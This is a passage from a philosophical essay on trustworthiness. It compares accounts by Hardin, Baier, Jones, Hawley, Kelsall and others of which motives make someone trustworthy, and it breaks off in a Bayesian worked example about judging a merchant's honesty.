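If Tom cares about Ella, he will presumably make sure he can use the pen. If he never bothers to learn, her parents may reasonably suspect that he doesn't care much, and their complaint about his competence becomes a complaint about his motives. Moral skill is even harder to separate from motive. Being unable to repair a car doesn't make anyone a worse person, but Jones argues that someone who can't tell honesty from rudeness is to that extent ethically deficient, because this discernment is part of honesty itself.

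Still, caring gives a person a reason to become competent but not the time or aptitude, and many highly skilled people care very little about those they work for. Cohen notes that a truster can doubt someone's competence without doubting her motives, or the reverse. We might think someone able but unreliable, or doubt that someone we have trusted for years can manage a new task.

Suppose two babysitters both fumble with the pen. One threw away the instructions that Ella's parents gave him, while the other read them twice, but they were for a different brand. Ella is in equal danger with either babysitter, but her parents could teach the conscientious one in five minutes and would probably ask him back. A lesson would help the careless one less, since he had already had the chance to learn. If a babysitter is stealing from the house, greater skill only makes him harder to catch.

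People tend to blame incompetence less than bad intentions, as Banu says, but they can't always tell which they are dealing with. She observes that in personal relationships we usually take competence for granted and blame failures on bad intentions, because we assume everyone knows what honesty is. When Ella's parents find the bruise in the morning, they may decide Tom was covering something up and never ring him again, although he only needed someone to tell him that parents always want to hear about a bang on the head.

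## Which motives have been said to make a person trustworthy?

A customer who can't tell two remedies apart asks a merchant which one she should buy. He knows that the cheaper one works just as well, and he tells her so. He was competent to advise her and willing to do it honestly. Some philosophers think this is enough to make him trustworthy, as long as he stays willing. Others hold what Hawley calls "motives-based" theories, on which he must also be willing for the right kind of reason. They disagree about whether that reason is that he wants to keep her as a customer, wishes her well, or thinks he owes her the truth. On a closely related view, it must matter to him that she is depending on his answer.

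### Wanting the relationship to last

Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, explains trustworthiness by self-interest. He argues that a person is trustworthy in some matter if they make the truster's interests in that matter part of their own because they want the relationship to last. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest". The merchant tells a regular customer the truth about the remedies because he wants her to come back, and he knows she may not if she finds out he wasted her money.

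Hardin wanted trust to be more than a bet that someone will behave conveniently. Faulkner (2017) explains in *The Problem of Trust* that Hardin thought Kant's neighbours could rely on him to walk past at eight but weren't trusting him to, because he didn't take his walk with their interests in mind. Hardin's account doesn't require trusters to know much about the person they trust. A customer may not know whether a merchant is kind or principled, but she can see that he wants her business.

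Faulkner uses an experiment called the Trust Game to show that this motive does not always make a person trustworthy. One player, the investor, has £100 and can send any part of it to another player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply whatever the investor sends, say by four, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends the whole £100 and the trustee returns half of the resulting £400, they end up with £200 each. But a trustee who cares only about money and expects to play only once will keep the whole £400.

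The trustee has a reason to share if he and the investor are likely to play again, since an investor who gets nothing back will probably stop sending money. Suppose the investor receives a new £100 each round, and after each round there is a probability p of another. A trustee who always returns half can expect to earn 200/(1 − p) pounds in total, while one who keeps everything gets £400 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore earns more when p is greater than ½.

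If both players know which round is the last, the trustee has no selfish reason to send anything back in that round. The investor can foresee this and will send nothing. That makes the previous round the last one that matters, and the same reasoning then rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Yet Faulkner reports that people generally do cooperate in one-off games with players they know nothing about, and think that the trustee ought to send something back. Encapsulated interest can't explain this, because the players have no relationship to preserve.

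Philip Pettit has proposed that people may be trustworthy because they want others to think well of them, a fairly self-interested motive that would also apply to one-off dealings. Someone who trusts you shows that she already thinks well of you, so the merchant might be honest with a passing traveller to keep the traveller's good opinion. Faulkner replies that the merchant may also want other things, such as the traveller's money, and that a stranger can't tell which desire is stronger. The merchant could also keep the traveller's good opinion by cheating her so skilfully that she never notices.

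Jones thinks that self-interest is the wrong kind of motive even in a long relationship. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she supports this with one of Hardin's own examples. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer and a merchant called Trifonov use army funds to make money for themselves. The arrangement suits both men until the officer's posting ends, when Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement. Jones argues that Trifonov had only ever cared about the officer's expectations as a guide to what would profit him. Hardin could accept this and still say that Trifonov was trustworthy while the relationship lasted. But the officer was presumably trusting Trifonov to give the money back, which always had to happen at the end of the relationship.

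An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is harder to reconcile with Hardin's account. An employer treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He values the relationship, and to preserve it he takes account of many of their interests. He can ignore their interest in not being objectified without risking that they leave, because they don't know about the daydreams. On Hardin's account he seems to be trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they found out why he employed them.

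Hardin's best reply is probably that his account covers only the truster's interests "in the relevant matter". As Jones reads him, a trustworthy person need only take on the interests that the truster is counting on them to advance. The employer could then be trustworthy about pay and hours but untrustworthy about how he regards his staff. This fits the ordinary view that we trust people in some matters and not in others. But if the women learned his reason, they would have grounds to worry about their pay and hours too, because he might well stop caring whether an employee stayed once he no longer found her attractive, however good she was at her job.

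### Goodwill

Baier holds that a trustworthy person acts out of goodwill towards the truster, whatever the truster has put in their care, or both. Her account excludes the employer because he cares neither about the women nor about what they want for themselves.

The main argument for requiring goodwill is that it explains betrayal. Baier pointed out that comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all rely on how other people will react, but that doesn't mean they trust those people. A blackmailer relies on his victim's fear, not her goodwill, so he can't complain that she has betrayed him if she goes to the police instead of paying.

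It seems that goodwill needn't be a moral motive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions authors who assume that it is. A merchant who gives honest advice because he is fond of his customers has goodwill towards them even if he never thinks of duty.

But we seem to trust plenty of people without supposing that they wish us well. Baier mentioned soldiers who lay down their arms, put out a white flag and trust the enemy not to fire. She suggested that minimal goodwill might be enough for trust. Jones, who defended a goodwill account in 1996, stretched the term further to cover general benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. A soldier who holds his fire because he takes the rules of war seriously would then be showing goodwill to people he hates.

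By 2012 Jones had decided that counting conscientiousness as goodwill made goodwill a "meaningless catchall". Saying that someone acted out of goodwill would then mean only that they had some positive motive, which might not be directed at the truster. But if goodwill means friendly feeling, the account excludes too many people. Jones describes a vexing morning when she snarls at everyone but still comes through for some of the people counting on her.

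Holton's confidence trickster raises a different problem, since he relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, develops the example using Bernie Madoff, the financier who defrauded many people who thought of him as a friend. In Cogley's version, Madoff tells a woman that he has found a wonderful investment and raised most of the capital, but can't go ahead without her. She is good-hearted and likes to support other people's plans, so he expects her to agree. If she refuses, he may be disappointed, but we would think him unreasonable if he angrily accused her of betraying him.

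Cogley shows that a further condition in Jones's 1996 account does not exclude Madoff either. The condition is that the truster expects the other person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought" that the truster is counting on her. Madoff can satisfy it because he has told the woman that he is counting on her and expects this to sway her.

Cogley's own solution is that a truster must believe the other person *owes* them goodwill. Friends, partners and parents owe it because of their relationship, which is why a friend you have slighted can ask, "Aren't we friends?" Madoff is only pretending to be the woman's friend and knows she doesn't owe him anything, so he can rely on her kindness but can't trust her.

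This solves the problem, but it leaves out some relationships that people ordinarily say involve trust. Cogley considers a customer who trusts her dry cleaner with a new shirt and gets it back torn. He suggests that she would feel angry and disappointed rather than betrayed, so this may not be trust in the sense he means. Anyone who agrees with Hawley that it can be reasonable to feel betrayed over a missed lunch will think this conclusion needs more argument. The customer with the two remedies is in much the same position as the customer with the shirt, and she would surely say she trusted the merchant's advice.

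The trickster example is also a stronger objection to Baier's definition of trust than to her view of trustworthy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the victim isn't trustworthy for the trickster, because he isn't trusting her. That may be right, but her friends could still have good reason to trust her, and her goodwill could still be what makes her worth trusting.

Jones's added condition better explains why trust can be unwelcome. If a new colleague you barely know announced that she was counting on you to look after her dog whenever she travels, you would mind that she was counting on you, though probably not that she thought you were kind. If trust were only confidence in another person's goodwill, it would be hard to see why you would object. On Jones's version, the colleague also expects you to be moved by the fact that she is counting on you, and you can reasonably resent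 that. Baier also recognised that trust can be unwanted, and suggested that proper trust gives the trusted person some opportunity to accept or decline it.

Goodwill may also not be enough to make someone trustworthy, even when the trust is welcome. Jones noted in 1996 that we can expect someone to be reliably benevolent towards us without trusting them. For example, a devoted brother might hide a frightening diagnosis from his sister because he thinks kindness requires it. If she would rather know, she may be sure that he loves her and still not trust him to tell her what the doctor said. Several philosophers, including Bernd Lahno and Carolyn McLeod, have concluded that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests. That would explain the sister's attitude, but it departs somewhat from Baier's idea that when we trust someone, we rely on their goodwill.

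### Integrity, obligation and virtue

McLeod argues that a trustworthy person acts out of moral integrity, which is a commitment to stand by their moral values. This gives a simple explanation of how we can trust strangers. When you ask a stranger for directions, you need only suppose that he is committed to common decency, and that a decent person wouldn't deliberately send a lost tourist the wrong way. You don't have to suppose that he likes you or hopes to see you again.

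According to Philip Nickel, a trustworthy person does what the truster relies on them to do because they are morally obliged to do it, and the truster ascribes this obligation to them by trusting them. If the woman next to you at the station agrees to watch your suitcase and you trust her, you take her to be obliged to watch it and expect her to do so for that reason.

Nancy Nyquist Potter considers trustworthiness a virtue. She calls a person fully trustworthy if their character leads them to take care of what others entrust to them in a way that is "neither excessive nor deficient". An example of excess is Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple. Potter distinguishes full trustworthiness from specific trustworthiness, which a person may have in one relationship and lack in another.

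For Potter, a trustworthy person responds to trust in a way that suits the relationship and is compatible with other virtues, such as justice and compassion. Such a person doesn't honour all trust, since someone might trust them to help hide a murder, or a mere acquaintance might trust them to behave like a close friend. The main attraction of Potter's account is that it explains why some people are so dependable. A merchant whose honesty is part of his character will stay honest after he sells the shop or while the inspector is away.

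Critics think these accounts moralise trust too much. Baier observed in her Tanner Lectures that a death squad may consist of "wholly trustworthy" colleagues. Each member may know that the others will turn up on time, keep quiet and never abandon him. If only a moral motive can make a person trustworthy, the members can't be trustworthy even to one another, which seems to misdescribe how the squad works.

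McLeod could perhaps reply that integrity means standing by one's *own* moral values. A killer who thinks that abandoning a comrade is the worst thing a man can do could then have the motive she describes, at least towards his comrades. Potter can't say this, because her trustworthy person also needs other virtues, and nobody very just or compassionate would join the squad. She would have to say that the members are trustworthy to one another only in the specific sense.

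Jones considers a similar defence of the virtue account. Courage, like trustworthiness, can serve bad ends, and we still call it a virtue. If courage in a bad cause isn't true courage, we can say the same about trustworthiness. She accepts that this answers much of the usual case against counting trustworthiness as a virtue, but she has another argument against it, about conflicting demands.

A spy has joined the command of a genocidal army to help the liberation army defeat it. The genocidal officers are counting on him to advance their cause, and the liberation army is counting on him to stop it, so he can't be trustworthy to both. Justice may require him to lie to the officers, but it would make no sense to say that *honesty* requires it. Jones points out that it does make sense to say that trustworthiness requires him to let the officers down, since he has to do it to be trustworthy to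 the liberation army. If trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and morality can't require anyone to exhibit a vice. But the spy ought to be untrustworthy to the officers, so trustworthiness is not a virtue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests two replies that Potter could make. She could say that the spy disappoints the officers' trust without being untrustworthy. This is hard to believe, because when the officers catch him, they are right to think that they should never have trusted him. Or she could say that he is untrustworthy towards the officers but still fully trustworthy as a person. That seems a better description of him. But it means that someone can have the virtue and still be the wrong person for some trusters to trust, and most trusters want to know whether they can trust a particular person in a particular matter.

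### Responding to being counted on

Jones's own account, published in 2012, is instead that a trustworthy person, besides being competent, would take the fact that the truster was counting on her as a compelling reason to act. For Jones, to count on something is to build it into your plans in a way that leaves you worse off if it doesn't happen. A compelling reason is one that other considerations don't easily outweigh, though an emergency might. Faulkner holds a related view, and so do Victoria McGeer and Pettit, writing together.

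In support of her account, Jones argues that it explains why philosophers have thought some motives suitable for a trustworthy person and others unsuitable. Friendship is suitable because a good friend treats your counting on her as a reason. Conscientiousness is suitable too, because a conscientious doctor will take account of how her patients depend on her, including patients she finds tiresome. Fear is unsuitable. An employee who is afraid of his boss will keep careful track of what she is counting on him to do, but only because she might punish him for not doing it. If he learns that she can't punish him this time, her counting on him will no longer move him, even though he is still afraid of her. Trifonov's self-interest is unsuitable for the same reason.

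The account also applies to strangers, because it doesn't require affection, a continuing relationship or shared values. Jones thinks this gives some reason for optimism about life in large cities, where people often move and don't know their neighbours. She says the fact that someone is counting on you can sometimes be enough by itself to motivate you.

People don't always behave better when they notice that someone depends on them. A mechanic who realises that his customer won't get a second quote may raise his price. Faulkner observes that an opportunist like this also responds to the customer's dependence, but that a trustworthy person responds in the appropriate way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in what Faulkner calls affective trust, the truster thinks the other person ought to prove dependable and expects him to do so for that reason. McGeer and Pettit's truster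 expects the "manifest fact" of her reliance to influence the other person's decision.

The most obvious objection is that people often don't know that anyone is trusting them. Baier mentioned travellers who fall asleep on trains and trust the strangers around them not to take advantage. A man reading a novel in the next seat may not have noticed that the woman beside him is asleep, so her dependence can't be his reason for leaving her bag alone. McGeer and Pettit say that a truster makes her assumption clear to the other person, which a sleeping passenger hasn't done. If Baier is right that such trust is common, their account omits many cases of trust.

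Jones can answer the objection, because her definition concerns what a person *would* do. The man with the novel is trustworthy if he would treat the woman's dependence as a compelling reason once he noticed it. In a note, Jones applies this to Kant, who she thinks probably was trustworthy about giving his neighbours the time, since he was obliging and would have cared that they were counting on him. But his regular walks didn't express that trustworthiness, because he didn't know the neighbours relied on them. If someone had told him, he might have taken the same walk partly for their sake.

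This seems a good reply when the question is whether a person is trustworthy. It also means that a person can do just what a truster hoped for without showing any trustworthiness. It is odd to say this of a thoroughly decent passenger, but no odder than saying that a brave man who slept through a fire didn't show his courage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia doesn't classify accounts of this kind as motives-based, although much in them concerns how a trustworthy person thinks. This is because Jones distinguishes a person's reason from the background that makes it a reason for her. A compassionate woman who helps an injured cyclist does so because he needs help. Her compassion explains why his need matters to her, but it isn't her reason for helping. Similarly, one merchant may care that a customer is depending on his advice because he likes her, and another because he takes pride in being careful.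 The encyclopedia counts such background states as motives, along with love and duty, but Jones doesn't require a trustworthy person to have any particular one.

Jones does exclude indifference and ill will, but only because of their effects. A merchant who despises his customer, or doesn't care what happens to her, is unlikely to treat her dependence on him as a reason to give her good advice. If he did, as Jones does on mornings when she feels misanthropic, he would meet Jones's condition. How to classify her account therefore depends on what one means by a motive. If a motive is the consideration that moves a person, her account does require a particular motive, because the truster's dependence has to carry weight when the trusted person decides what to do.

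Kant, who didn't know his neighbours' habits, didn't have a trustworthy motive for his walk on any of these accounts. He wasn't trying to preserve a relationship with the neighbours, do them a kindness, fulfil an obligation to them or respond to their dependence on him. If they had needed him to go past at seven instead of eight, none of his reasons for walking would have led him to change his routine. Hardin, Baier, the defenders of moral motives and Jones all want the trusted person's reasons to be connected in some way with the truster's interests or claims, so that the person has a reason to adjust when those change. The self-interested merchant's reasons are connected with the customer's interests only as long as he wants the customer to come back.

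## Must the motive be good, merely permissible, or neither?

The prudent merchant charges a regular customer a fair price every week. If someone told her that he was honest only because honesty was good for trade, she might reply that his reasons were his own business. Several philosophers would agree, because they think a person can be trustworthy whatever their motive. Others define trustworthiness by goodwill or moral integrity, and so require a particular kind of motive. A condition between these positions could rule out some motives without requiring any particular one.

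### Doing without motives

The simplest way to side with the customer is to treat trust as a judgement that relying on someone carries little risk. Jones calls such accounts "risk-assessment views". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require only that a person be willing, for whatever reason, and likely to stay so.

Even ill will could then make someone trustworthy. Suppose you ask a neighbour to keep an eye on your house while you are abroad. He detests you and would love to spoil your trip with news of a burglary, so he watches the place day and night. You might be wise to rely on him, but no wiser than you would be to rely on a good burglar alarm. This is why critics such as Jones think that risk-assessment views fail to distinguish trust from reliance.

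Richard Holton keeps the difference without mentioning the trusted person's motive. He finds it in the truster's "participant stance", which means treating someone as responsible for what they do. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, compares this stance to the attitude we take when we praise or blame people rather than handle them like machines. A truster who takes this stance is ready to feel betrayed, but a confidence trickster isn't, because he regards his victim as a tool.

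But being ready to feel betrayed doesn't make the feeling fair. Jones objects that people sometimes fail us by accident. Hawley describes a man who has come to rely on his partner to cook every night. He treats her as a responsible person and may well be grateful to her, but he knows that she doesn't want dinner to become a matter of trust. If she doesn't cook one evening, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed. Holton also writes mainly about the truster, and says little about what the trusted person has to be like.

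Margaret Urban Walker adds the requirement that trustworthy people do what we are entitled to expect of them. She points out that when we hold people responsible, we expect them to act as they should, even if we predict that they won't. You can predict that a colleague will be late again and still expect her to be on time. Walker allows trustworthy people a wide range of motives, including goodwill, "pride in one's role" and "fear of penalties for poor performance". A nurse who checks every dose because she is afraid of losing her licence could be as trustworthy as one who does so out of kindness.

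Jones also lets trustworthy people have various motives, but she rules out indifference and ill will, whereas Walker rules out no motive. Walker's account does need a way to tell which expectations are reasonable, since the man waiting for his dinner might believe that his partner *should* cook it.

### Keeping one's commitments

Hawley holds that we may expect people to do what they have committed to doing. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To be trustworthy in some matter, it is enough to act in accordance with the commitment, "regardless of motive".

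You can have a commitment in this sense without feeling determined to keep it. If you accept an invitation to a friend's party and then can't be bothered to leave the house, you are still committed to going. People can also acquire commitments without saying anything, for instance by taking on a job. The commitment doesn't have to be to the person who trusts them, either. If your daughter's friend promises to take her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do so, even though the promise was made to your daughter.

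Hawley's main argument against requiring a good motive comes from distrust. If trusting people means relying on their good motives, then distrusting them presumably means suspecting bad ones. But Hawley points out that we should distrust someone who lies and cheats to get what she wants, even if she bears nobody ill will. We also don't have to distrust everyone who bears us ill will. Hawley imagines a deeply honourable person campaigning to have her sent to prison for her "real and heinous crimes". The campaigner wishes Hawley harm and is doing her best to bring it about, but she campaigns honestly, so Hawley doesn't need to distrust her.

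The example shows that ill will isn't enough for distrust. It less clearly shows that motives don't matter when we do rely on someone. Hawley hasn't entrusted the campaigner with anything, and she might feel differently if she had to leave the campaigner her house keys.

In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant (2022) describes a case that has commitment and reliance but not trust in the sense that interests Hawley. Alice, a detective, is building a case against a crime boss who is blackmailing a man named Smith. She learns that Smith has agreed to rob a shop, and plans an operation around the robbery. At the last minute, Smith defies the blackmailer. Alice believed that Smith had a commitment to rob the shop and relied on him to meet it, so by Hawley's definition she trusted him. But Smith has never spoken to her, and she would have no reason to feel betrayed. Tallant thinks she trusted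 him only in the way one trusts a ladder.

Kirton objects that people can feel betrayed by someone who has kept every commitment. His main example is a navy veteran whose story appears in Judith Herman's *Trauma and Recovery*. After his ship sank, the man and several other enlisted men clung to a raft for about twelve hours before a destroyer arrived. Its crew first rescued the officers, who were already fairly safe in lifeboats, and left the men on the raft in the water for another six or seven hours. Some of the enlisted men drowned. The veteran knew that the navy's procedure was to save officers first, yet he felt let down by his own side, and this upset him more than the enemy attack or his fear of dying.

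A defender of Hawley might say that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to save the men in most danger. Kirton thinks this is ad hoc, because the only sign of such a commitment is that the veteran felt betrayed, and the navy's explicit policy was meant to release the rescuers from it. Nor can the defender say that the veteran was mistaken about the rescuers' commitments, since he had no illusions about them. Kirton accepts that nobody can blame the rescuers for betraying him, but thinks an account of trust should explain why he could feel betrayed. His explanation is that when we trust people, we care about whether we matter to them for our own sake.

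This is a more serious problem for Hawley's account of trust than for her account of trustworthiness. She could say that the rescuers were perfectly trustworthy, and that the veteran had trusted them to do more than they had undertaken. But he was horrified that his own side thought him expendable. His complaint is about how they regarded him, and it applies even if they followed the procedure exactly.

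### From commitments to obligations

Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, propose that a trustworthy person is one who is strongly enough disposed to fulfil their obligations. They apply this to being trustworthy both in general and in a particular matter, such as keeping your secrets. Since dispositions can be stronger or weaker, people can be more or less trustworthy.

If rescuers ought to go first to the people in most danger, then the destroyer's crew in the shipwreck failed in an obligation even though they kept their commitment. A naval officer might deny that the crew had any such obligation in wartime.

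Hawley had already argued that trust depends on commitments rather than obligations. In her example, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows no law applies. Each has an obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has committed to holding fire. Hawley thinks a stranger who shoots would display many vices, but not untrustworthiness. Tallant replies that this shows only that trust would be inappropriate in the desert, not that it would be impossible. That may be so, but it doesn't make the gunman untrustworthy, because he never led anyone to count on him.

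Kelp and Simion's account is about dispositions, so it covers what a person would do as well as what they have done. This matters for the prudent merchant, whose record with his regular customers may be spotless. The account doesn't require any particular motive, but the merchant's disposition is weak largely because of his motive.

### Trusting someone as a friend

An example in Kelsall's *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* (2022) is a problem for all these accounts. John tells a personal secret to Charlie, whom he considers one of his closest friends, and Charlie promises to keep it. In fact Charlie doesn't like John at all and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. If keeping one's commitments is enough to make one trustworthy, Charlie is trustworthy. But John would be deeply hurt if he found out why Charlie kept the secret, and reluctant to trust him again.

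Kelsall thinks a defender of Hawley can explain this without making any motive part of trustworthiness. He argues that whenever we trust someone to do something, we also trust them *as* something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger. The relationship determines whether they need a particular motive. Friends are supposed to act out of goodwill, so Charlie isn't a trustworthy friend. But a beggar can trust a devout Christian who has vowed to help him, even if he knows she will do it out of religious duty, without any goodwill towards him. Voters can trust a politician who promises to legalise gay marriage, even if she only wants to improve her reputation. If she drops the promise after the election, they can fairly say she betrayed them. By the same reasoning, someone who calls a plumber needn't mind that he has come for the money.

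Kelsall also compares two characters from *Dracula*. Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality, which Kelsall stipulates are so strong that nothing could overcome them. Van Helsing is devoted to his friends, but in some unlikely circumstances someone could persuade him to abandon them. If reliability were all that mattered, Renfield would be more trustworthy. Kelsall accepts that in one sense he is, since he is less likely to let his master down. But Renfield could never be a trustworthy friend, which Kelsall considers finer than being a trustworthy minion.

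Kelsall's proposal explains why we mind about motives much more in some relationships than in others. He also suggests that Charlie may not have kept his commitment at all, since John was trusting him to keep the secret out of goodwill. I find this less convincing, because Charlie promised to say nothing and has kept that promise. Kelsall himself allows that John could still trust Charlie to keep the secret after learning the truth. It would be simpler to say that Charlie was trustworthy with the secret but was only pretending to be John's friend.

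If the relationship alone decides which motives are good enough, we also have no independent basis for objecting when the relationship itself is bad. A master may expect his slave to obey out of fear, but that doesn't make it acceptable for one person to control another through fear.

### A motive that doesn't wrong the truster

The permissible-motive condition requires a trustworthy person to be competent and to act on a motive that doesn't wrong the truster. The motive doesn't have to be kind, dutiful or otherwise admirable.

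The weaker of two readings, which we can call the no-wrong reading, requires only that the motive not wrong the person who trusts. The prudent merchant meets this condition because his regular customer can't complain that he wants her money. She knows that shops exist to make a profit, and she probably chose his for her own advantage.

A useful test of a motive is whether a truster who discovered it could fairly object to it or would merely be disappointed. The sexist employer fails this test because the women on his staff, even if they have no complaint about how he treats them from day to day, could fairly object to his daydreams if they knew about them.

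Charlie's case shows that whether a motive is acceptable can depend on what the trusted person has let the truster believe. Charlie wronged John by pretending to be his friend, not by wanting to be on good terms with a rich man. If he had told John openly, "I'll keep your secret because you might be useful to me," John might have thought this rather grubby, but Charlie wouldn't have deceived him.

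The reading assumes that a motive can wrong someone even when the conduct it leads to is fine, which not everyone will accept. The neighbour who watches your house hoping for a burglary does exactly what you asked, and it is hard to say whether his secret hope wrongs you or just makes him unpleasant. The employer is an easier case because he acts on his desire every time he decides whom to keep.

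The Stanford Encyclopedia and Kelsall both come close to the view that a trustworthy person may have any motive that doesn't wrong the truster, though neither proposes it as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the employer is untrustworthy "because of why he treats them well", and Kelsall accepts self-interest in a politician but not in a friend.

The no-wrong reading gives the merchant's regular customer little basis for predicting how he will treat her next month. If he decides to sell the shop and overcharges her in his last week, he will be acting on the same wish for profit that led him to charge her fairly for years, when she had no complaint about his motive.

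### A motive that holds when advantage changes

A more demanding reading, which we can call the steady-motive reading, also requires the motive to keep the person acting rightly when doing so no longer benefits them. The prudent merchant does not meet this requirement, because he is honest only while it benefits him. A merchant who is honest on principle meets it, and one who is fond of his customers may too.

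In *Trust: A Philosophical Study*, Thomas Simpson (2023) gives a reason for wanting this kind of steadiness. People you threaten or manipulate lose their reason to do what you want when they find a way to escape or see through the trick. Someone who accepts your trust as a reason is less easily put off by a change in circumstances. Simpson admits that force and manipulation can also last a long time, as authoritarian governments and abusive relationships show.

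McGeer and Pettit also come near this reading. According to Kelsall, they separate the dependability of a person's trustworthiness from its durability. Dependability is how many situations the person responds well in, and durability is how well that response holds up against possible disruptions such as fear or a bribe. Kelsall illustrates the difference with a strongman who can lift heavy weights almost anywhere but runs away if he sees a mouse. Jones comes near this reading too, because she wants a trustworthy person to treat the truster's dependence as a reason that other considerations can't easily outweigh. But none of them states the condition in the form given here, and Barbara Herman, who makes a similar demand on the motive of duty, was writing about moral worth.

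Nobody's motives could survive every possible change, so the steady-motive reading needs a limit. A patient can reasonably want a surgeon who won't recommend an unnecessary scan to earn a little more, but not one who would calmly keep operating while kidnappers held his children. The motive should presumably withstand the temptations likely to arise in what the truster is relying on the person to do. The strength of those temptations will differ between a corner shop and a bank.

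There is reason to ask both whether the motive will last and whether it wrongs the truster. Kelp and Simion ask only for a strong disposition to do the right thing. But suppose the sexist employer's desires never fade, so that every woman he hires can count on fair treatment until she retires. His disposition is as strong as anyone could want, yet the women still have a complaint about why he employs them.

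A defender of Hawley could reply, as Hardin could, that the employer is still trustworthy about pay and hours. But most employees also trust their employer, without saying so, not to be using them for something he has to hide.

### Five cases

The positions are easier to compare if we apply them all to the same people. Each person below competently does what someone trusts them to do.

- The prudent merchant charges a regular customer fairly for the sake of trade. He would overcharge her if that became profitable.
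- The sexist employer treats the women on his staff fairly so that he can go on daydreaming about them. He would stop caring how he treated one of them if he no longer found her attractive.
- A surgeon removes a patient's gallbladder for the fee. She has no particular feeling for the patient and wouldn't do it unpaid. But she thinks a fee buys a proper operation, and she wouldn't cut corners even if nobody could find out.
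- A housing official detests an applicant and would be delighted to turn her down. He approves her claim because the rules entitle her to it.
- A friend has promised to drive you to hospital at five in the morning. He comes because he is proud of never having broken a promise, and would come even if nobody else ever heard about it.

Holton isn't in the table, because his account describes the truster's attitude. Some of the verdicts are inferences from what the philosophers say about other examples.

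| What makes a person trustworthy | Merchant | Employer | Surgeon | Official | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting as one should (Walker) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A disposition to meet obligations | Weakly | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever motive the relationship requires | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
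| Permissible motive: no-wrong reading | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissible motive: steady-motive reading | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanting the relationship to last | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goodwill | No | No | No | No | No |
| A moral motive | No | No | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |
| Responding to dependence (Jones) | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Requiring goodwill would exclude all five people, at least if goodwill means caring about the truster. Excluding the official looks like a mistake, because the applicant is better off with him than with a kindly clerk who bends the rules for people he likes. With the official, she can get what she is owed without having to please anybody. But she still has reason to fear his dislike where the rules don't settle what he should do. If she has left a box blank on the form, for example, the rules may allow him either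 to call her or to reject the claim. If his sense of duty stops at the rules, he would make that choice based on his dislike of her.

The surgeon's fee explains why she operates, but not why she does it carefully. Her patient is relying on the care, so the fee doesn't make her less trustworthy. If she recommended unnecessary operations because they earned her more, she would be in the same position as the merchant. Defenders of moral motives may also accept her, since someone who thinks she owes her patient a proper operation is acting on an obligation.

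Jones could accept the surgeon, the official and the friend, but only if they give weight to the fact that someone is counting on them when they decide what to do. The descriptions leave that open, since the official might approve the claim without considering what would happen to the applicant if he didn't.

The friend who is proud of keeping his promises divides people who otherwise agree. Kelsall would have to say that he isn't trustworthy as a friend, because he isn't acting out of goodwill. You might be a little hurt to learn that he got up at half past four for the sake of his record. But you trusted him to be there at five, he was there, and he would have been there in any weather. His pride doesn't wrong you, so he meets the permissible-motive condition on both readings. Most people would likewise say that he is completely trustworthy but could be warmer.

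Hardin's view, that a trustworthy person wants the relationship to last, gives exactly the opposite results to the steady-motive reading. He counts the merchant and the employer as trustworthy, because they need the other person to stay, but not the three who would do the right thing even if they never saw the other person again. On Kelsall's more generous reading of Hardin, a person need only take on the truster's interests for some reason or other. The Christian who helps the beggar out of duty would then qualify, and the official could too, but so would Charlie.

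The merchant and the employer also show how the two readings of the permissible-motive condition differ. If motives don't matter, both men are trustworthy. On the steady-motive reading, neither is. On the no-wrong reading, and probably on Kelsall's view, the merchant is trustworthy and the employer isn't. There is something right about this, since a customer who learned the merchant's motive would probably keep buying from him, while many of the women would start looking for another job.

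But she would be wise to watch for signs that he was about to sell the shop. If she could count on hearing about a sale in time, his motive might be good enough for her, though not for the traveller.

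## How can anyone tell what moves another person?

Suppose a woman has just moved to the merchant's town. She will sometimes need his advice about remedies and cannot check it, so she wants to know whether he is honest on principle or only because honesty is good for trade. Her neighbours all say that he has charged them fairly for years, but a prudent merchant would have done the same. She could ask him for his reasons, though a prudent man might well claim to be principled.

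### What a fair price is evidence of

Some invented probabilities show how much she can learn from his sales. Suppose she starts out thinking he is as likely to be principled as prudent, so her probability that he is principled is 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should weight each possibility by how likely it made the new evidence. She hears about a hundred honest sales to regular customers. If both kinds of merchant were certain to make those sales, her probability stays at 0.5, and another thousand such sales wouldn't change it.

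Then a neighbour mentions a cousin who passed through last summer and bought a lamp. The shop was empty, the merchant had no reason to expect him back, and the cousin has since found out that the price was fair. Say that a principled merchant would charge a fair price in these circumstances with probability 0.95, since he might make a mistake, and a prudent one with probability 0.2, since he might be too busy to think of cheating. Her probability that the merchant is principled is now

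0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

The same sum gives the other results below, starting from 0.5 each time.

| What she learns | Probability of this if he is principled | Probability of this if he is prudent | Her new probability that he is principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred honest sales to regulars | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
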